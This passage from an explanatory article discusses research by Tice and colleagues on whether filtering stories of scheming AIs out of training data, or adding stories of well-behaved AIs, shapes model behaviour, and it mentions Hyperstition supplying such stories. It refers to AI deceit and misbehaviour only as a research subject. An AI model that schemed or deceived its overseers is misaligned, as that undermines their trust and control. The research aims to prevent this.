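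A developer who was still worried could filter the stories out of the training text without restricting their publication, but the model would lose the warnings along with the bad examples. Tice and colleagues suspect that their filtered model had learned too little about deceit to recognise when a situation invited misbehaviour. Many of their documents about well-behaved AIs show the AI considering a harmful action and explaining why it won't take it, and training on those documents worked much better than leaving the subject out. A model trained without any mention of scheming AIs might also be less useful for catching one.

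Adding stories is therefore more promising than removing them, and people have begun writing stories for this purpose. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments.
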